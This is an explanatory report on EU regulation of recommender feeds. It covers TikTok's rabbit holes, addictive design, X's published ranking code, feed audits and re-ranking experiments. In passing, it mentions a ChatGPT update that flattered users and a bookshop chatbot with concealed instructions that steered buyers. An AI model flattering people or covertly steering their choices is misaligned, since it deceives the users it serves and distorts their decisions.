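The Commission's findings of 6 November concern what TikTok recommends. The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the "For You" feed shows, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole" and says it can damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults in particular. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said regulators in the EU had never before directly challenged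 a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

The investigators studied about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. Officials argued that hundreds of such videos in a row are harmful, even if a single one may be harmless.

TikTok already tries to prevent this, but the Commission found its measures ineffective. The company's "dispersion" techniques, meant to vary the feed, did not reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while because the algorithm prioritized viewing time.

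Viewing time can cancel out a user's request to see less of a topic. To use invented numbers, suppose each second spent watching a topic adds 1 point to its score, and pressing "not interested" subtracts 60. If someone presses the button on a dieting video but then watches four more for 20 seconds each, those views add 80 points, and dieting ends up 20 points higher than before the request.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop choosing videos based on viewing time and to rely more on what users say they want. It also wants regular tests of the algorithm and controls that are easier to find. Milli and colleagues' simulation of a Twitter feed based on users' stated preferences suggests that relying on those preferences could make a feed less hostile, though the simulated feed also showed people less from their political opponents.

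If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would have much less information about the tastes of the many people who watch without pressing anything. The change might not stop every rabbit hole either, because people also press like on videos that upset them. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that someone may like or share a video because the subject deserves attention, without wanting to see more of it. A recommender that still counted likes as interest would steer that person toward more such videos, only more slowly.

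TikTok said the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements about how its platform works, and that the platform gives users "direct and intuitive control". Some outside evidence supports the Commission's account. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, writes that two Amnesty International studies documented how the feed can draw children who engage with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content.

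### When the company holds the evidence

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a company to report the ways its product may hurt people. The company has a reason to be vague, because a frank report could help the Commission build a case against it and a vague one is harder to contradict. The company also has the data needed to check the report.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) found that TikTok acknowledged the danger of "Concentrated Content" in its 2025 report. This is TikTok's term for repeated videos on a theme that its rules allow. But TikTok rated this danger only as part of a category that also includes excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the risk for the whole category as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. A reader can't tell how high TikTok rated the risk of rabbit holes,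 or whether that risk was greater for children.

The evidence for the lower rating is also weak. TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals is not evidence of whether it works. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show someone fifty permitted videos about loneliness in a row. The report does not specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and it measures user controls by how many people use them rather than by how their feeds change.

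TikTok may have much better evidence. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported that an internal review showed TikTok had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This does not establish that the feed caused his death. But comparing the control group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure, which is what the Commission needed to know.

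The DSA supplements platforms' self-assessments with outside checks. The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and ran its own tests, and one official said it "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Independent auditors also check the largest platforms every year, although the platforms choose and pay them. Researchers could provide another check, but in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave them inadequate access to public data, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

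The self-assessment still had some use. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own reports, which makes it harder for the company to argue that nobody could have foreseen them. The duty to self-assess would work better if the Commission specified what to measure, such as how often a 14-year-old who watches three dieting videos sees another within the next hundred videos.

The Commission's evidence is also hard to check. Officials keep the test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and the full February findings were still unpublished in March 2026. TikTok can inspect the file, but independent scientists can't yet judge whether the tests were sound.

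### Whether "addictive" can be proved

Heavy use does not prove addiction. *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (Daher, 2026) reports a figure cited in the TikTok case: 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app. Some of them may be unable to stop, while others may enjoy it or have little else to do. Use after midnight is a better indicator of addiction, since most teenagers have school in the morning, but it does not distinguish a compulsion from a bad habit.

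An experiment could better show whether infinite scroll keeps people on TikTok longer than they want. TikTok could ask users how long they want to spend on the app, then switch off infinite scroll for a random half. If that half came closer to their targets than the rest and did not miss the feature, it had probably been keeping them there against their wishes. TikTok could run this test in a few weeks, but an outside researcher would struggle to run it at all.

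The Commission alleges that the companies failed to assess a foreseeable risk properly and reduce it, so it does not have to prove a medical addiction. The word "addictive" still matters in public debate and may matter in court. Carolina Are, a social media researcher at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that courts and policymakers now want to test whether the term is correct.

Julian Morgan objects on legal grounds in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), arguing that a public authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough to show what the company must do. The DSA does not define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay. Article 35 allows the Commission to publish guidelines on particular risks, but it has issued none on addictive design under that article. Morgan, who considers compulsive use a serious harm, thinks this omission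 will count against the Commission in court.

The objection that Meta had too little warning is weaker for children than for adults. Article 35 lists changes to a service's design and recommender among the possible remedies. In July 2025 the Commission also advised platforms, in guidelines under Article 28, to turn off autoplay for minors by default and not to expose them to endless scrolling. The guidelines encourage but do not require platforms to protect adults in the same way. A court could therefore accept the case on minors and still find that Meta had too little warning about adults.

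### Effects on lawful speech

Officials stressed that the November case was not about removing content. Creators could still lose part of their audience, because a feed that shows fewer videos about eating disorders will also show fewer by people describing their recovery. Seeing several of those recovery videos in a row may comfort some viewers and harm others.

The remedies differ in how far they require anyone to judge speech. For dispersion to work, TikTok has to decide which lawful subjects become dangerous when repeated, and a regulator that demands more dispersion influences that list. Removing viewing time from the formula, adding breaks and switching off autoplay affect videos about cooking and grief alike, so nobody has to decide which lawful speech is harmful. These remedies are better for anyone worried about censorship, but they target harmful videos less precisely.

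Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the US House Judiciary Committee has accused the EU of using its digital rules for censorship. The accusation fits the addictive design cases poorly, because infinite scroll works the same way whatever the videos are about. It is stronger against the November findings, in which the Commission singled out particular lawful subjects.

### Delay and interim measures

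The Commission took two years to issue its first findings on TikTok's addictive design. In the X case, it took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a decision. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Meta's in December 2027 and on TikTok's rabbit holes in April 2028, and appeals could add years. These cases could take longer than the X case because the decision against X concerned more specific duties, such as the advertising database. In *Commission’s preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA is a good step* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the February findings but called enforcement slow.

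A settlement could be faster. The Commission closed its case on TikTok's advertising database with binding commitments seven months after its preliminary findings. Morgan sees the Meta findings mainly as an opening offer in such a negotiation, because they propose a specific redesign before a court has decided whether the Commission can demand it. A settlement might give users a safer feed sooner, but it would be negotiated mostly in private and would not produce a ruling that binds other platforms.

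Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points to interim measures as another option. The DSA allows the Commission to order them during an investigation if there is an urgent risk of serious harm to users. The Commission came close to doing so in April 2024, when it threatened to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

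That scheme was new and easy to switch off, while viewing time is part of TikTok's main product. After more than two years of investigation, the Commission might also struggle to convince a court that the matter had suddenly become urgent. A narrow order would be easier to defend, such as one requiring TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos on sensitive subjects to minors until the Commission reaches a decision. TikTok would have lost some viewing time if the findings later proved wrong, but some of the harm the Commission describes could not be undone.

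### ChatGPT under the DSA

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to be designated this way, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* reported that the Commission had hoped to decide on the designation in the first quarter of the year. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

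ChatGPT's search function had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in October 2025 and later 159.1 million, far above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. It was less clear whether ChatGPT counted as a search engine, because the DSA defines one as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT writes an answer instead of listing links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users. The Commission concluded that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as a search engine.

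*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation makes ChatGPT's search function subject to duties on risk assessments, safeguards, independent audits and data access. It is less clear whether these duties apply when someone talks to ChatGPT without searching the web. The flattery in the April 2025 update appeared in ordinary conversations about people's ideas and relationships. If the duties cover only search, OpenAI might not have to assess that kind of harm, even though the same model writes both kinds of answer.

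The rules could still require OpenAI to disclose some information about ChatGPT's advertisements. The company would have to list in a public database any advertisements it shows with search results in the EU. Article 40 also lets the Commission demand that a company explain how it designs and tests its algorithms. The Commission could use that power to ask whether OpenAI considers advertising revenue when it chooses between versions of ChatGPT.

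### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited some manipulation outright since February 2025. The ban can apply to feeds as well as assistants, but a case has to meet several conditions:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so materially distort their behaviour.
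- People make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can cover techniques that distort behaviour even if that was not the company's objective. But a company could argue that the word "purposefully" excludes a system that learned from people's ratings to flatter them.

The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of commercial steering. For example, the bookshop chatbot with concealed instructions probably changed many people's choices, but only to a different popular novel. A $750 difference in the price of a flight comes closer to significant harm. An assistant that talked someone who could not pay the rent into a payday loan would come closer still. It could also break a separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of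 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban is therefore most useful against severe harm to individuals. A shop that costs a million people 20 cents each would probably fall outside it. The DSA is better suited to harm spread thinly over many people, because it covers risks to society as a whole.

### Ranking under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with competition. It applies to services such as Amazon's shop, whose owners the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Franck and Peitz find that it constrains how gatekeepers design recommenders but does not regulate "recommendation power" as such, their term for the position of a platform that controls what users notice and that businesses depend on to reach those users.

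Article 6(5) of the DMA bans self-preferencing and requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. The DMA's definition of ranking includes virtual assistants and applies even when a service presents only one result. A single recommendation from an assistant could therefore break the rule, but only if the Commission had designated the service.

Article 13 of the DMA forbids gatekeepers from evading their obligations, and Franck and Peitz consider how a gatekeeper could use a recommender to do so. For example, a gatekeeper's booking site might demote hotels that charge less on their own websites, even though the DMA gives hotels the right to charge less there.

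The DMA gives less protection to users whose interests conflict with those of all the sellers. Its ban on self-preferencing does not cover a shop that favours whichever outside seller pays the highest commission, although the shop may breach the requirement of fair conditions. The ban also does not cover a feed that shows a teenager hundreds of dieting videos by independent creators.

### The proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act

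The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would stop platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals when they choose what to show children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. The rule would give the Commission a firmer legal basis than Articles 34 and 35, but the word "solely" could make it nearly useless. Ranking formulas often have hundreds of other terms, so a platform could claim that it already complies. A limit on how much engagement may count, or a ban on particular signals such as viewing time, would be harder to avoid.

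The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law aimed at addictive design and unfair personalisation. On 9 November 2026 Isola described it as still forthcoming. It may require companies to give consumers effective controls to switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. These controls would help people who already want to use an app less, but the Commission's complaint about TikTok's existing tools is that they leave the effort to the user. After the Commission proposes the law, the European Parliament and the member states must agree on the text before it can take effect.

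## Published code, outside audits and independent re-ranking

The European Commission can demand a platform's internal documents, but most researchers and users cannot. X is the best test of whether publishing code can make up for that lack of access, because no other large social network has published so much of its recommender. When X released more code in August 2026, it said that people should be able to find out whether a platform limits their reach, whether the system is fair and "why they see particular content", according to Social Media Today.

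### The weights that Twitter published in 2023

X, then still called Twitter, first published much of its recommender's code on 31 March 2023. The weights were not in the code. Twitter adjusted them often and stored them elsewhere, so it had to publish them separately, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Twitter soon replaced the first set, which it said dated from before Elon Musk bought the company. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones, including these:

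| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retweet | 1 | 2 |
| Visit to a profile | 12 | 24 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | 150 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | −148 |
| Report | −369 | −738 |

With these weights, a 0.1% chance that a user would report a post cancelled out a 74% chance of a like. A reply was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets, though some write-ups, including *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, put it at 27 retweets.

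Narayanan welcomed two features of the formula. It did not raise a post's score when users lingered over it, as people often do with trashy content they would never share. Its large penalty for negative feedback also gave users some influence over their feeds. X has since added lingering to the actions it predicts.

The code also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that this did not mean the posts reached two to four times as many readers. Doubling a post's score might move it from 400th place to 300th, where still nobody sees it, or from tenth to first. Only Twitter could measure the effect on reach, by running an A/B test.

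Readers also found labels in the 2023 code that marked whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann treats earlier versions of the code as evidence that the algorithm favoured Musk's posts. Twitter said it used the labels only for statistics. Counting posts by group does not change their ranking, so the labels alone do not prove favouritism.

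### Later releases

In 2025 X added code showing that it used Grok, its own large language model, to moderate, label and rank posts. In January 2026 it published a new system that relies on a Grok-like model for its predictions, but withheld the weights "for security reasons". In *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (Engadget, 2026), John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted", and Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz said it lacked the trained model needed to run it.

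X has since answered some of this criticism. In May it added a version that outsiders can run with a small trained model, according to Bessi (2026). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that on 13 August X published the weights, more of the ranking code and the filters that remove posts, making the published code 10 to 15 times larger. X also introduced an "Under the Hood" page, where people who have posted at least ten times in a month can download statistics on the labels X has applied to their account or posts. The page helps people who suspect that X is hiding their posts, but does little to explain to readers why they see a particular post.

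Publishing the weights lets outsiders follow changes they would otherwise have to guess at. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the August weights cut the value of a reply from 13.5 points to 5. Peter Mick, an X user who checks each release with the help of an AI model, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 by early December. A like is worth 0.708 points, so the December penalty cancels out about 79 likes.

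In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick also describes a rule under which posts that fish for replies would earn no points for those replies. But the public code doesn't include the switch that activates the rule, so Mick could only guess that X was already using the rule.

### Where the public code ends

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, looked for such gaps systematically in the 2025 code, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They started with the finished feed and traced each decision backwards until they either found its source or reached something X had not published. They then sorted the components into four classes:

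| Class | What a reader can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its numbers | The formula that converts an account's reputation to a score from 0 to 100 |
| II | The rule, but not the numbers in use | A reduction for posts from accounts the user does not follow, set to 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III | That the system calls a component, and what comes back | Grok's labels for posts |
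| IV | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts |

Bekavac and Mayer found that the published code was missing 13 models, services, lists and settings that the live system depended on. The components that filter and rank posts fell into the two least visible classes, and X's growing use of Grok made the problem worse. The code also contained 36 references to settings that the current system no longer used, so a reader who did not check for this could easily describe an abandoned rule as a current one.

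The August 2026 release filled some of these gaps, most importantly the weights used to score posts. According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, X still had not published the live model's trained parameters, the instructions it gives the model that labels posts, or several filtering cutoffs. Readers can now calculate a post's score from its predicted likes, replies and reports, but they cannot see what X predicted for a real user.

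Publishing more code would not solve this. Narayanan points out that two different models trained on the same data usually behave more alike than two copies of the same model trained on different data. X's training data records what its users did, so publishing the data or a model trained on it could violate their privacy.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is what X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). An independent check would improve the releases' credibility more than another large batch of code would.

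### Rebuilding the ranker

Published code can still be useful for experiments. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker, trained it on posts about the 2024 US election and simulated how changes to the formula would affect tweets linking to unreliable websites. Among tweets with equal total engagement, replies accounted for 33% of engagement with these tweets and 46% with tweets linking to reliable sites. Under the ordinary formula, likes and retweets can make up for having fewer replies.

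Changing the weights did little to reduce the spread of unreliable sources and sometimes increased it. Li and Gao therefore propose multiplying a tweet's whole score by a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the system predicts few replies and quotes. At a moderate setting, this reduced unreliable sources' share of views by 5% and raised expected engagement per view by 17%.

The reduction is small partly because replies already made up most of the score. For the average tweet from an unreliable source, the rebuilt ranker predicted a 23.8% chance of a reply. Each reply is worth 13.5 points, so this prediction contributes 3.2 of the tweet's total score of 3.9, and likes and retweets add little.

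Li and Gao also count replies as thoughtful engagement, but people on X often reply to argue, so their rule could favour provocative posts. The rule also does not identify falsehoods. Among the 400 tweets that a language model rated, the rule moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the others. Li and Gao had to train their own model, so their results may not hold for X's model.

### Four ways to study a closed feed

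Researchers without access to the live model have to observe what a feed shows people or ask the company for data. The table gives an example of each main method, taken in order from *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), *Does This Button Work?* (Mozilla, 2022) and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

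| Method | Example | What it required | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated accounts | Audit of X's feed after the 2024 US election | 1,120 accounts run for 24 days | The accounts may not behave like people |
| Donated data | Test of YouTube's feedback buttons | 22,722 volunteers | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Browser extension | Re-ranking of three platforms for six months | 17,095 installations, which yielded 9,386 usable participants | It misses what people see on their phones |
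| Legal request | A German non-profit's request for X data on the 2025 election | A court case | The data may be late or incomplete |

Democracy Reporting International went to court for access to X's public data, and in February 2025, less than three weeks before Germany's election, a Berlin court ordered X to provide it. X contested the order, and the dispute was still unresolved when Germany voted.

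Data supplied by a company can also contain errors that outsiders have no way to notice. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had voluntarily given researchers left out about half of its American users. Researchers are therefore better off combining methods, such as checking a platform's data against what volunteers' browsers recorded.

### AI agents as simulated users

Most simulated accounts follow a fixed script, such as watching every video on one subject, or do nothing but scroll. Morosini and colleagues instead used language models, which can respond to content much as real users do. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and created 80 accounts for each. For each post, a model playing the persona selected whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

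Some accounts had the same persona but displayed a different age, gender or location. The model received identical instructions for each of these accounts, so if those listed as 55 saw more toxic posts than those listed as 25, the difference must be due to the displayed age or chance. Comparing real 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds could not establish this, because they also behave differently.

X showed posts to the accounts more than 200,000 times between 5 and 28 November 2024. Its algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning material than the chronological feed. For right-leaning accounts, it also contained less left-leaning material. The 2023 experiment with real users also found more conservative posts in the algorithmic feed.

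Displayed age, gender and location made almost no difference on average. For individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance would produce, so roughly half of them could be false positives. The study is therefore better evidence that X responds to such details than of how it treats any particular group.

Morosini and colleagues argue that a language model's biases cancel out when accounts with the same persona are compared. The argument holds for the tests of age, gender and location, but it is weaker for the comparison between the two feeds, because the algorithmic feed depends on which posts the model liked. If the model liked more political posts than a real person would, its likes would have led X to show it more politics. The accounts were also only weeks old, whereas X has years of activity data on many of its users.

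### Legal and technical barriers

Platforms have made much of this research harder. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through volunteers' browsers. X ended free access for researchers in 2023 and charged from about $42,000 a month for large amounts of data. Since November 2024 its terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts collected in a day without permission. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over its research, but a US judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 as an attempt to punish the group for its speech.

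Morosini and colleagues worked with a law clinic and relied on a US ruling, Sandvig v. Barr, which they read as allowing researchers to break a site's terms of service. That case concerned criminal law, so a platform could still close the researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract.

In December 2025 the Commission decided that X had violated qualifying researchers' right under the DSA to use public data. X's terms prohibited these researchers from collecting the data themselves, and its application process made access unnecessarily difficult. The €120 million fine also covered X's advertising database and its misleading blue checkmarks. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. The decision established that a platform cannot use its terms of service to override researchers' right to use public data, but it did not give them access to the ranking model.

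### Changing X's feed without its permission

A browser extension can also change a feed, which lets researchers test a ranking that the platform would not agree to try. Piccardi and colleagues' *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains the technique. The extension intercepts posts before they appear, a model scores each one, and the browser displays them in the new order. Users stay on the normal site and see real posts from real accounts.

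Piccardi and colleagues used this method in the X experiment mentioned earlier, which Science published in 2025. They recruited 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, or hostility towards the other party. For ten days the extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others, while control groups kept the normal order.

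People who saw fewer of these hostile posts felt about 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while people who saw more felt about 2.5 points colder. These opposite effects make it more likely that the posts themselves changed people's feelings, and not merely the disruption of their usual feed. Piccardi and colleagues found no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans.

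The Meta experiments of 2020 found no effect on such feelings, perhaps because cutting reshares or like-minded sources is less precise than targeting hostile posts, as Piccardi and colleagues did. Cutting like-minded sources removes many harmless posts and leaves hostile ones from opponents.

Their experiment lasted only ten days, so it cannot show whether the change would persist. The extension worked only on computers and could reorder only the posts that X had already sent, so the experiment could not measure the effect of selecting different candidate posts.

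### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues extended this approach to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two methods of their own. The 9,386 participants received either the normal feeds or one of these:

| Method | What it did | Change in polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
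| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add news | Inserted posts from 95 credible, politically varied news sources | −0.044 SD |

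Taken together, the five methods reduced the index by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi's 2.1 points, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party, whereas part of the 1.5-point drop in the newer experiment came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party.

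The researchers tested ten main outcomes. Even if the feeds had changed none of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one reaching the usual threshold for significance. The estimates for all five methods were in the direction expected from the earlier experiment, which makes the result more convincing. But the new feeds had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence.

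Re-ranking had a small effect on usage, which differed between platforms. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. X's normal feed therefore does not seem to maximise the time people spend on its desktop site. A company might still reject re-ranking if it reduced replies, advertising revenue or use on phones.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the researchers added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. Both methods replaced some posts people might have valued with posts from accounts they did not follow. Ranking toxic posts lower and constructive ones higher reduced polarisation without significantly worsening participants' experience, which makes it the most promising of the five methods. Jigsaw, the Google unit whose software scored the posts, partly funded the tests of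 that method and of uprank bridging.

Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed. The researchers expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because users would then have a reason to write less divisive posts. Facebook's 2018 ranking change shows that users adapt what they post, but they might also learn to imitate the signs of compassion that the software rewards.

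### Feedback buttons and topic controls

People who dislike their feeds can also try to correct them. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested how well this worked on YouTube in 2022. Its volunteers installed an extension with a button for rejecting a video. Depending on the group to which Mozilla had randomly assigned them, pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a control group, none. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos:

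| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Even YouTube's most effective button prevented less than half of the unwanted recommendations. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. Not blocking whole topics is a reasonable default, but the risk of echo chambers is a weak reason to overrule someone who has asked not to see videos about a subject.

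Newer controls let users adjust topics more directly. TikTok has sliders for seeing more or less of a subject, and in December 2025 Instagram began showing users an editable list of topics it had inferred they liked. The list shows users how the system has classified them, but it would take a test like Mozilla's to find out whether asking for less of a topic has a lasting effect. The Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button had no lasting effect.

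X's published weights do not show how much pressing its "not interested" button changes later recommendations. The 55.72-point penalty applies to the predicted chance that someone will press the button. A press only gives the model another example to learn from, and does not subtract 55.72 points from the next similar post.

Companies seldom publish how many people use these controls. In the 2023 experiment on X, 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed, which takes one tap to select. Controls that require people to correct a feed repeatedly probably attract fewer regular users, so a safer default would protect more people than another settings page.

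### Letting other companies rank the feed

Users could instead choose who ranks their feed. In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed "middleware", independent services that would filter or order a platform's posts for users. A parent might choose a service run by a children's charity, while a scientist might choose one that favours links to research. The social network Bluesky already lets people create and share feeds. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that reorders feeds according to 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

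The main privacy objection is that someone who lets an outside service rank their Facebook feed also gives it access to posts that friends shared only with them. Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal began in a similar way, when a quiz app used by about 270,000 people collected data on up to 87 million. A service could avoid much of this risk by handling only public posts, as Bluesky's feeds do, or by running on the user's own device.

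Platforms also have commercial reasons to object. They would still pay to store and deliver the posts, but would lose control over how long people stay and which posts appear beside advertisements. The ranking services would need income too, and one funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platforms to maximise engagement. Charging a subscription would avoid that problem but limit the service to people willing to pay.

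Users might also choose ranking services that reinforce their opinions and, like Milli and colleagues' simulated feed, show them less from their political opponents. But a choice of services would let people replace a ranking they dislike while staying on the platform their friends use.

Without a platform's cooperation, developers can offer such services only through tools like browser extensions, and they risk being sued. In 2024 Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked a US court to rule in advance that he could release an extension that would let users empty their Facebook feeds by unfollowing everyone. The judge dismissed the case as premature because Zuckerman had not yet built it.
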